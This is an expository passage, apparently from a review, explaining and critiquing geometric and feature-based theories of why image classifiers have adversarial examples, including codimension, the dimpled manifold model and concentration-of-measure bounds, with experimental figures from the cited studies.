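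Even if they are right, ordinary regularisation may not help. Tanay and Griffin normalised each pixel, a standard preprocessing step, before training on the digits, and then chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. Test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, but the angle was 86°. Normalising magnifies pixels that hardly vary, so a weight that is small after this step can be very large relative to the original pixel. When they instead equalised the variance along the principal components, the angle was indistinguishable from 90°, and an adversarial change needed to be only about 10⁻¹⁸ long. That classifier also fails under minute random noise, so it's a poor model of deep networks, which tolerate noise well. But both cases show that a penalty on weights prevents tilting only if the weights act directly on the pixels, which is not true of most layers in a deep network.

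### Codimension

A boundary can tilt a long way even if the classifier gives each unused input only a small weight. Suppose F = x₁ + 0.1(x₂ + … + x₃₀₀₁), where the two classes are again at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, and the other 3,000 inputs are always zero in the data. The gradient has length √(1 + 3,000 × 0.01) ≈ 5.6, so the distance from each class to the boundary is 0.18 and the tilt is 80°. With only one unused input of the same weight, the distance would be 0.995.

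The codimension of the data manifold is the number of unused directions, or the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that high codimension is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. To withstand any change of length up to ε to any natural input, a classifier has to be correct everywhere within ε of the manifold. This region, a tube around the manifold, has as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has only a few. The training data lie on the manifold, so a classifier can fit them perfectly and still be wrong in much of the tube.

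Their main theorem on codimension is about a training method that guarantees correct answers within ε of each training point, which is how they idealise adversarial training. Suppose that there are n training points on a manifold of dimension k and k-dimensional volume V, and that ε is small enough for the tube not to run into itself. The balls of radius ε around the training points then fill at most a share

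n · (ε^k / V) · π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)

of the tube, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a fixed number of training points, this share approaches zero as the codimension grows.

One of their test datasets, PLANES, consists of two parallel squares, one per class, with sides of length 20 and a gap of 2 between them. The training set has 450 points, enough for every point on the squares to be within a distance of 1 of a training point. With ε = 1, the formula reduces to about 3.5/d, so the balls fill at most 35% of the tube in 10 dimensions, 3.5% in 100, and 0.35% in 1,000, even though they cover the squares completely in every case.

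This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube is close to its outer surface. With a codimension of 100, less than 0.003% of the tube's volume lies within 0.9ε of the manifold. A ball around a training point extends a distance ε along the manifold, but only 0.44ε to the side at a height of 0.9ε above it. At the surface of the tube, the ball shrinks to a single point.

The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the tube, but a classifier may still be correct there. Codimension makes errors off the manifold possible, and the learning method determines whether they occur. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, does well. Moving an input perpendicular to all of the data increases its distance to every training point but doesn't change which one is closest, so the label stays the same. In a setting like PLANES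 with k-dimensional classes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the ball-based method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as nearest neighbours for the same robustness. This gap depends on the dimension of the manifold, not on the codimension.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested neural networks on data whose codimension they could vary. On CIRCLES, two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, the robustness of ordinarily trained networks fell steadily as the number of unused dimensions increased. This is good evidence that codimension matters, because the circles stayed the same and the training samples covered them densely. On PLANES, they used adversarial training with ε = 1 and still found adversarial examples at distances below 1, and these distances shrank as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped, but the network remained less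 robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 450 points.

They also found that nearly all adversarial changes on CIRCLES were almost perpendicular to the data, but in high dimensions almost any direction is. The last column of this table gives the share of random directions expected to be this close to perpendicular.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
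|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the networks' adversarial changes are clearly more perpendicular to the data manifold than random changes would be. At 100 the difference is slight, and at 500 the adversarial changes are less perpendicular than random ones. Images have codimensions in the thousands, so near-perpendicularity alone is not evidence that a network's adversarial changes tend to point off the manifold more than random ones do.

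High codimension isn't necessary for adversarial examples either. Gilmer's group trained classifiers on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where the codimension is 1, and found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that these spheres were undersampled, whereas their experiments sample the manifold densely to isolate the effect of codimension.

Curved data pose another difficulty, even without any unused dimensions. Networks of rectified linear units have boundaries made of flat pieces, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that keeping such a boundary farther from the data takes more pieces. For circles of radius 1 and 3 in a plane, their formula shows that separating the classes takes at least three straight segments. Staying at least 0.9 away from both circles takes at least eight segments, and staying 0.99 away takes at least 23. In this case,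 a robust boundary has to follow the curve of the data more closely than one that only separates the classes.

### The dimpled manifold model

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain why errors can occur close to the manifold, but not how the boundary comes to lie there. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* proposes that training has two phases. In the clinging phase, usually fast, the boundary moves very close to the data manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, it develops shallow bumps that put each training example on the correct side.

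The paper illustrates this with points on a horizontal plane halfway up a cube, where clusters of red and blue points alternate like the squares of a chessboard. The trained network's boundary was an almost horizontal sheet close to the data, dipping below the red clusters and rising above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. An adversarial change therefore only has to move a red point slightly downward, not sideways to the nearest blue cluster.

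The proposed explanation is that training pulls the boundary toward the data as it corrects mistakes. If the boundary starts above the sheet, the blue clusters are on the correct side and the red ones are not, so correcting the red clusters pulls it down. If it starts below, correcting the blue clusters pulls it up. A steep vertical slope in F also makes the task easier, because shallow dimples can then give the two colours very different scores.

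Low-dimensional pictures show both phases clearly, but the evidence for real images is less direct. In a ten-class network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly during the first few passes through the training set, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits a fast clinging phase followed by a slower phase, but distance alone can't show that the boundary has dimples. The paper also notes that the initial distance was already quite small, so the boundary didn't have to move as far as in the low-dimensional pictures.

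The model offers an explanation for a strange result that Andrew Ilyas and co-workers reported in 2019. They made adversarial examples for one network, labelled them with the wrong classes it assigned, and trained a second network only on these examples. The second network still classified many ordinary images correctly. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance h below the cat images and h above the guacamole images. An adversarial cat, labelled "guacamole", is then 2h below the original cat. If the second network's boundary passes h above this altered image, that boundary is h below the original cat, in the same place as the first. The argument is only a sketch, since the paper doesn't measure these heights in an image network.

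Transfer between networks is harder to explain, and the paper lists it as the main open problem. Two networks' boundaries can both run close to the same manifold, with the cat images above one boundary and below the other. Moving a cat image downward would then fool the first network but take the image farther from the second network's boundary. Transfer therefore requires the networks to share a manifold and to assign the same off-manifold directions to the same classes.

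### Measuring on-manifold and off-manifold changes

To test the model on images, the researchers had to estimate the manifold. They used autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short list of k numbers and then reconstruct it. Small changes to those numbers produce k directions in the input space, which stand in for the manifold near that image. The researchers then ran an attack three ways: without restrictions, only along these directions, and only perpendicular to them. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* reports these average l2 distances:

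| Dataset | Input dimensions | k | Unrestricted | On-manifold | Off-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.300 | 1.87 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.152 |

The attack needs a perturbation about four to six times as long if off-manifold changes are forbidden, but forbidding on-manifold changes hardly affects it. In one perturbation, the on-manifold part opened the loops of an 8, making it more like a 2. In another, it turned the grass around an aeroplane blue, like the sea around a ship. Off-manifold changes looked like noise around the object.

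These distances are also close to what we would expect if the networks had no preference for off-manifold directions. If the boundary is flat and the gradient of F points in a random direction, an on-manifold attack has to travel √(d/k) times as far as an unrestricted one, as with random subspaces. The predicted ratios are 7.0 for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet, and the measured ratios are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. The paper proposes a similar test, which compares the length of each unrestricted adversarial change with that of its on-manifold part. This ratio exceeded the value for a random vector only on CIFAR-10.

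This undermines the claim that networks develop unusually steep slopes off the manifold, but not the weaker claim that off-manifold slopes make boundary distances small. A classifier with the same scores and on-manifold slopes as the real networks, but no off-manifold slope, would be several times as robust. When most directions are off the manifold, even a gradient spread evenly over all directions reduces robustness.

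The estimate of the manifold is rough. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, far greater than the adversarial distances of 0.3 and 0.149. The mean squared errors in the same paper imply much smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these also exceed the adversarial distances. The autoencoder's directions may still be approximately right, but the results can't establish that natural images lie on the estimated manifold at the scale of an adversarial change.

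### A proof for two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues prove that off-manifold slopes can be left over from before training. They consider a network with d inputs, m hidden neurons and a single output,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0)

where the sign of N gives the class. Each weight in wᵢ starts as a random number with variance 1/d, each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the wᵢ. The data lie exactly in a flat subspace through the origin, and ℓ is its codimension.

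Each gradient descent step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value. The network therefore still responds to off-manifold changes in the input with these initial weights.

If k of the m neurons are active at an input (wᵢ·x is not negative), the perpendicular part of the gradient has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). When half the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are unused, this bound is 0.47, regardless of the number of inputs. The length of a typical input grows as √d, while the scores of the inputs nearest the boundary grow only as a power of log d before training effectively stops. For large enough d, the change needed to cancel such a score should therefore be small relative to the input.

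A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because neurons can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that one exists. To lower the output, they add up the perpendicular weights of all the neurons with negative uᵢ, subtract those of all the neurons with positive uᵢ, and move the input in that direction. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so this move raises the input to every negative neuron and lowers the input to every positive one. Moving the opposite way raises the output. The direction is the same for every input, up to a sign that depends on the class, so this is a kind of universal perturbation.

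The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which the researchers describe as a technical limitation. The limitation is severe, since an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image allows at most eight hidden neurons and one the size of an ImageNet image allows about 200. The bound on the length of the change is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have the useful sign, the bound is at least 45 times the network's output, whereas a CIFAR-sized input with entries of about 1 has a length of 55. The theorem establishes a mechanism, but it does not show that this mechanism accounts for the tiny changes that fool real image networks.

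The perpendicular slope is proportional to the size of the initial weights, so starting with smaller weights should move the boundary away from the data in off-manifold directions only. Melamed and colleagues tested this in a three-layer network, using MNIST images reduced to their 32 main components. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by larger and larger factors increased the distance to the boundary for off-manifold and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect for on-manifold attacks. This is the strongest causal evidence among the studies of off-manifold directions described here, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the boundary distance changed as predicted.

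Regularisation should also help, because a penalty on the squared weights shrinks unused weights by a constant factor at each step, but this can be very slow in practice. The MNIST classifier in the dimpled manifold experiments had such a penalty, but its published settings would shrink an unused weight by only about 1% over all of training.

Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Transfer between networks is also hard to explain this way. If off-manifold slopes were only leftover random weights, two networks with different starting weights would have nearly perpendicular weak directions, and an adversarial change for one would affect the other no more than random noise. But when Szegedy and colleagues scaled up adversarial changes and transferred them between digit classifiers, the changes caused far more errors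 than equally large noise.

Some of the weak directions must therefore come from the data. These are most likely directions in which images vary a little, because training can adjust the weights there and different networks can learn similar weights. The boundaries of Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines tilted along such directions, but never along directions in which the digits did not vary.

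## The feature-space view: one unnecessary feature is enough

A classifier can depend on a feature that people ignore. A spam filter, for example, may count words in a font too small to read. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) base a global explanation of adversarial examples on this mismatch. They argue that a single unnecessary feature, one that the classifier uses and a person does not, makes a classifier vulnerable however accurate it is.

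### Two sets of features

Wang and colleagues call the source of the true labels the oracle. For photographs, the oracle is usually a person, and they assume the oracle is never wrong. They describe both the classifier and the oracle as a feature extraction step g followed by a simple decision c, such as checking whether a weighted sum is positive. The classifier is f₁(x) = c₁(g₁(x)) and the oracle is f₂(x) = c₂(g₂(x)). In a deep network, c₁ is the last layer and g₁ is everything before it.

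Each also has its own distance, d₁ or d₂, which compares the features of two inputs instead of their pixels. An altered input x′ is then an adversarial example for x if

- the classifier's answer changes, so f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′);
- the oracle's answer stays the same, so f₂(x) = f₂(x′);
- the two inputs are close for the oracle, so d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ for some small δ₂.

Most earlier definitions limited the size of the change in a pixel norm and assumed that the correct class stayed the same. But a large enough change can turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that then answers "8" is right. Later theoretical work made a similar correction. A review published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, describes "error region robustness", a measure that doesn't count a changed answer as an error if the correct class has changed too.

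The new definition is also broader than the usual one. If a person ignores the background when identifying dog breeds, replacing a lawn with a beach leaves d₂ at zero. If a classifier then changes its answer, the new image is an adversarial example, even though nearly every pixel is different and the change is plainly visible.

### Strong-robustness and topology

Strong-robustness is defined over all pairs of inputs that the oracle labels alike and that are less than δ₂ apart in the oracle's features. A classifier is strong-robust if it gives both inputs in such a pair the same label with probability above 1 − η, where η is small. Wang and colleagues look for the conditions under which a classifier is strong-robust by comparing which inputs are close for the classifier with which are close for the oracle.

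To compare them on the same inputs, they define d₁′(x, x′) as the distance d₁ between the classifier's features for x and x′, and define d₂′ the same way for the oracle. These are pseudometrics, which behave like ordinary distances except that two different inputs can be at distance zero. For example, if a classifier keeps only the first three numbers of each input, and two inputs agree on those three, d₁′ between them is zero.

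A topology describes closeness without fixing a unit of distance. It consists of the open balls, which each contain every input within some radius of a centre, and all the sets built from them by unions and finite intersections. Doubling every distance leaves the topology unchanged, because the balls are the same sets with doubled radii. One topology is finer than another if it contains all of the other's sets.

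The central result, Theorem 4.4, concerns classifiers that are continuous almost everywhere. In the proofs this means that two inputs less than δ₁ apart in the classifier's features receive the same label with probability 1. According to the theorem, such a classifier is strong-robust if and only if

d₂′(x, x′) < δ₂ implies d₁′(x, x′) < δ₁

for all pairs of inputs. The "if" half is simple: inputs that are close for the oracle are then close for the classifier, and so share a label. Wang and colleagues describe this condition as the classifier's topology being finer than the oracle's. By their own definition of "finer", it should be the other way round, so the inequality is the safer guide. Their Theorem 4.2 gives a stricter sufficient condition, topological equivalence, in which closeness in either feature space implies closeness in the other.

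Corollary 5.1 applies the theorem to unnecessary features. The dimension of a feature space is the number of independent numbers needed to specify a point in it. Suppose the oracle's space X₂ has n₂ dimensions, the classifier's space X₁ has n₁ > n₂ dimensions and properly contains X₂, d₁ and d₂ are both norms, and the classifier is continuous almost everywhere. Then the classifier is not strong-robust, because two inputs can agree on everything the oracle uses and differ only in an extra feature. The distance between them is zero in the oracle's space but can be large in the classifier's, so the condition fails.

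By Corollary 5.2, if the feature spaces are identical and d₁ and d₂ are both norms, the classifier is strong-robust, even if the norms differ.

### What the theory would explain

If the theorems hold, a classifier can be accurate only if it has every feature that the oracle uses, and any additional feature prevents it from being robust.

| Has all of the oracle's features | Has unnecessary features | Can be accurate | Strong-robust |
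|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

The second row would describe deep networks, but test accuracy can't distinguish it from the first. The decision step c₁ doesn't appear in the conditions for robustness, so retraining the last layer of a vulnerable network should not help. Designers would have to change how the network extracts features instead.

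The most convincing example comes from malware detection. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Weilin Xu and co-workers mutated malicious PDF files to evade two learned detectors, and succeeded every time. The detectors used features that have nothing to do with whether a file is malicious, such as whether it has a long comment section, so an attacker could change these features without altering the harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues conclude that security engineers are wrong to assume that adding features always helps.

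The theory could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data may learn many of the same unnecessary features, because those features correlate with useful ones. The correlation would also give each feature's weight the same sign in both networks, so a change that lowers the correct class's score in one would lower it in the other. Weights left over from random initialisation can't produce this agreement in sign. Wang and colleagues did not test the idea, but it fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial changes transferred much better when they were scaled up, since a second network might give the same feature less weight and so need a larger change.

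### One extra feature with a small or a large weight

A two-feature example shows how much the theory leaves open. The oracle labels an input by the sign of x₁ and ignores x₂. The classifier uses the sign of F = x₁ + a·x₂, where a is the weight on the unnecessary feature x₂. If x₂ is zero in all natural inputs, the classifier is perfectly accurate for any a. But according to Corollary 5.1, it is never strong-robust.

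For the input (1, 0) with a = 10, moving x₂ to −0.11 gives F = −0.1 and flips the label. With a = 0.1, x₂ has to move to −11 to give the same F. The oracle does not use x₂, so both altered inputs are at distance zero from the original in its feature space, and both count as adversarial examples. But if x₁ and x₂ are pixel values, the second change is 100 times as large as the first in pixel space. If x₂ can only range from −1 to 1, no change to x₂ can flip this input's label when a = 0.1.

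The corollary is therefore about whether adversarial examples exist. The size of the change needed depends on the feature's weight a and on how quickly the feature responds to the pixels. If a pixel change of length 1 can move the feature by s, flipping the label through that feature takes a change of length about F/(a·s). A feature with weight 0.1 that responds 100 times as fast as one with weight 10 therefore needs the same size of change. The product a·s is the feature's contribution to the slope of F at the input, so this global cause acts through a local quantity. Many features with small weights can add up to the same slope, as they do when the data have high codimension.

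The size of the weight matters even under the paper's definition of strong-robustness. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and consider pairs of inputs with almost equal x₁. With a = 0.1, the classifier gives both inputs the same label in 96.7% of these pairs, so it is strong-robust for η = 0.05 despite its unnecessary feature. With a = 10, the labels match in only 50.2% of pairs. Both results contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that this probability can only be 0 or 1.

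The corollary fails at a = 0. The classifier still extracts x₂, so its feature space is still larger than the oracle's, but x₂ does not affect the label. The error is in the "only if" half of Theorem 4.4, whose proof assumes that inputs far apart in the classifier's features must receive different labels. Two very different photographs of cats can be far apart and both be labelled "cat". Wang and colleagues themselves mention a classifier that gives every input the same answer, which is strong-robust whatever features it extracts. The corollary needs the further condition that changing the unnecessary feature alone can change the label, and the existence of adversarial examples then follows almost by definition.

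This also weakens the claim about the last layer. Reducing a from 10 to 0 removes the vulnerability completely, though it changes only the decision step. Retraining the last layer is bound to fail only if the network's features mix information the oracle uses with information it doesn't, as they may when a layer stores several features along overlapping directions.

Corollary 5.2 goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose that the oracle perceives x₂, so that d₂ is the ordinary distance in the plane, but still labels by x₁ alone. The two feature spaces are then identical, and the corollary implies that the classifier with a = 10 is strong-robust. But moving x₂ by −0.11 from (1, 0) still flips the classifier's label. One can defend the corollary by choosing δ₂ below 0.1, the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary, but any classifier is safe within some small enough distance of an input that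 isn't on its boundary. The issue doesn't arise in the proofs because they use the same δ₁ for every input, even though inputs nearer the boundary need a smaller one.

The same classifier is thus either never robust or always robust, depending on whether the oracle uses x₂ at all, even though the same change fools it in both cases. A topology discards the sizes of distances, but an account of small changes needs them.

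### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues first compared random and adversarial changes by shifting every pixel value by the same amount, with the signs chosen either at random or by the fast gradient sign method. After shifts of 10 on the 0–255 scale, three CIFAR-10 networks were still 94% to 95% accurate with random signs, but only 21% to 30% accurate with adversarial signs. The researchers infer that the inputs close to an image in a network's feature space form a very thin ellipsoid in pixel space, so a short step in the thin direction causes a large change in feature space.

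That may be so, but the comparison doesn't show whether any of the networks' features were unnecessary, because a linear classifier has a similar gap even if the oracle uses all of the classifier's features.

A second experiment changed the training to improve the features. The new method, which the paper calls Siamese training, gives the network each image alongside a copy with random noise and penalises the distance between their features in the layer before the decision. Stability training, an existing method, penalises differences between the final outputs instead. Accuracy under the same attack, again with shifts of 10, was as follows.

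| Training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 91.5% |
| Stability | 20.3% | 93.3% |
| Siamese | 66.0% | 92.8% |
| Adversarial | not tested | 95.6% |

Stability training did slightly better than Siamese training on MNIST, although the CIFAR-10 result seems to strongly support working on the features. Both methods adjust all the layers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feature extraction. The fast gradient sign attack is also weak. Hoak, Li and McDaniel point out in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that some defences make gradients uninformative, so gradient-based attacks fail and the model looks more robust than it is. Researchers now usually use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one without gradients. The 2016 figures don't show how much of the rise to 66% would remain under AutoAttack.

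In *DeepCloak*, the same group (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) then tried removing unnecessary features directly. They measured how much each feature in the layer before the decision changed between training images and their adversarial versions, then set the features that changed most to zero, without retraining. In a CIFAR-10 network with 256 such features, removing 1% of them raised accuracy under attack from 29.6% to 39.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.3% to 93.7%. Removing 2% raised accuracy under attack to 42.3%, and removing more brought no further gain.

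Other networks improved much less. With 10% of features masked, accuracy under attack rose from 23.6% to 26.3% for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, from 25.5% to 29.7% for a Wide ResNet, and from 55.9% to 58.4% for a small MNIST network. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), calls the gain in robustness "not substantial". Gao and colleagues also appear to have tested every masked network on the same altered images. If so, an attack aimed at the masked network might be more effective.

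The method selects features that an attack can move, and people may use some of those features too. Setting a feature to zero has the same result as setting its weights in the last layer to zero, so the method in effect changes that layer. The 10-point gain on the first network is therefore evidence against the claim that the decision step makes no difference.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) started from a similar premise, that input spaces are often "unnecessarily large". It detected adversarial examples by checking whether the network's prediction changed on a simplified copy of the image. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that attackers could get around this check by making examples that the network classifies the same way before and after simplification.

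### Can anyone specify a person's features?

The theory requires the oracle's feature space, which is available for some tasks. Xu's group opened each of their altered PDFs in a virtual machine and recorded what it did, to check that it was still malicious. The recorded behaviour can serve as the oracle's features. Engineers still use learned detectors because running every file is slow.

The oracle's feature space, X₂, is much harder to specify for photographs. Wang and colleagues cite neuroscience research that describes human vision as a series of processing stages ending in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, followed by a simple decision. On this view, X₂ is the pattern of activity in IT. In their experiments, though, they replace d₂ with the l-infinity norm on pixels, so their measurements don't use the oracle.

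Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested how stable IT activity is under small image changes. They recorded from 21 sites in macaque IT, fitted a network to predict the responses, and used it to design the changes, refining the network over six days of recording. Relative to their normal range of response, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Even changes with an l2 norm of 1, smaller than turning one pixel from black to white, altered the responses. Changes of norm 10 made sites respond more strongly to images from their least preferred categories than they normally did to images from their most preferred category.

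If d₂ is a distance between IT responses, some changes that people barely notice are therefore not small for the oracle, and the definition would exclude them. The experiment isn't conclusive, because each change targeted a single site and the overall pattern of activity may have changed much less. It also didn't test whether the monkeys would have categorised the images differently. But it does show that we can't assume imperceptible changes to an image are always small in IT activity.

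The theory also makes a testable prediction that an accurate, strong-robust classifier uses the same features as the oracle, so more robust networks should agree with people more. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, on each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

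The classifiers' average agreement with participants had to be 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree, exactly one matches the participant. Results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks evidently use some but not all of the features people use.

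Broader comparisons also find only a loose connection between robustness and similarity to the brain. Across 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues found that average similarity to primate neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to macaque visual cortex than ordinary ones. However, *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, matched human brain scans better than the original.

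These results don't refute the strict form of the prediction, because no network in these studies is close to strong-robust. The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to make their images had robust accuracies of only 42% to 62% under AutoAttack, with pixel shifts of up to 4 on the 0–255 scale. These classifiers may still depend on many features that people ignore, including some that help classify ordinary images, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed.

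## The dimension view: high-dimensional inputs and class regions

Better training might remove unnecessary features and tilted boundaries. Several theorems published in 2018 and 2019 show that when the inputs have enough dimensions and the data are spread evenly enough, errors must lie close to almost every input, whatever the classifier's design. The mathematics is mostly sound, but researchers dispute whether photographs meet these conditions and whether the number of input dimensions matters in itself.

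### Concentration of measure

About 10% of an ordinary globe's surface lies within 6° of the equator, compared with about 98% for a sphere in 500 dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so with d coordinates, a typical one has size about 1/√d. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so it is usually small when d is large, whichever direction is chosen as the pole.

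Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. Nearly every point is close to any set that fills half the space. An isoperimetric inequality makes this precise for the sphere. Among all sets that cover half of the sphere, the half-sphere has the fewest points within a given distance of it, so no other boundary that halves the sphere has fewer points near it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the consequence: however a sphere, ball or cube is divided into a few sizeable parts, most points are near a part other than their own.

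A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so about 1% of strings have more than 5,116. A classifier that errs only on those strings is 99% accurate, but an attacker who can change 117 bits can make it err on half of all strings. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes the general result that changing on the order of √d bits in a d-bit string is enough to raise an error rate from 1% to 50%.

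### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose that a classifier's boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an image. Someone adds Gaussian noise to the image, which means an independent random number with standard deviation s for each of the d inputs. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, whatever d is, so the noisy image crosses with probability Φ(−r/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, then

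r = −s Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, this gives r = 2.33s, while the length of the noise is about s√d. The two compare as follows for s = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Input | Dimensions | Boundary distance | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour pixel | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet image, 224 pixels square | 150,528 | 0.23 | 39 |

A network that fails on 1% of noisy ImageNet images has an error about 170 times closer to the clean image than the noisy images are. This is the √d rule for random noise, adjusted for the error rate.

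Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). For each test image, they found the noise level s at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the distance r to the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while staying within a norm bound. Most images fell close to the line r = 2.33s. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the line predicts. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from the networks' performance in noise, so explaining them requires no strange property of the boundary.

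Individual images can fit the formula less well. With s = 0.08, one network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, where the network labeled the image "indri" (a kind of lemur). If the boundary that close were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri", so either it does very badly on this photograph in noise or its boundary with that class isn't flat.

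The formula also helps explain why training on noise helped so little in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. Noise no larger than the adversarial change rarely reaches the boundary, so it gives the network few mistakes to learn from. Ford and colleagues trained with s up to 0.4, which gives noise vectors a length of up to about 22 on CIFAR-10. This did move the boundary away from the images, though adversarial training moved it farther.

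The formula does not fully explain why r is small, though, because s and r both describe the position of the same boundary, and the equation connecting them does not include d. A network with a boundary 0.23 away will fail on 1% of images with noise of s = 0.1, and vice versa, but the formula does not explain why either is true of the network.

### The best shape for a boundary

For a given error rate in Gaussian noise, a flat boundary gives the largest median distance from a noisy image to an error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies are errors, the median copy is at most −sΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This bound holds for error regions of any shape, and a flat boundary attains it. Ford and colleagues measured five networks and found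 all of them close to the bound. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

The theorem limits how far the median noisy copy can be from an error, but not how far the clean image can be. Suppose a classifier errs only on inputs more than 5.71 away from a particular CIFAR-10 image. With s = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies are that far out. The median noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one, about 25 times the distance for a flat boundary. So even in high dimensions, a network could make errors in noise and still have no adversarial examples near its clean images. Real networks do roughly follow the flat-boundary formula at clean images, but this depends on the shape of their boundaries and had to be established by measurement.

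### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar limit for natural inputs instead of noisy ones, by choosing data simple enough to allow it. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about

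−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √d

With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this is 0.10. Doubling the distance requires reducing the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from these spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack that could move only along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the theorem allows an average distance of up to 0.23, so the errors were somewhat closer than the theorem requires. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

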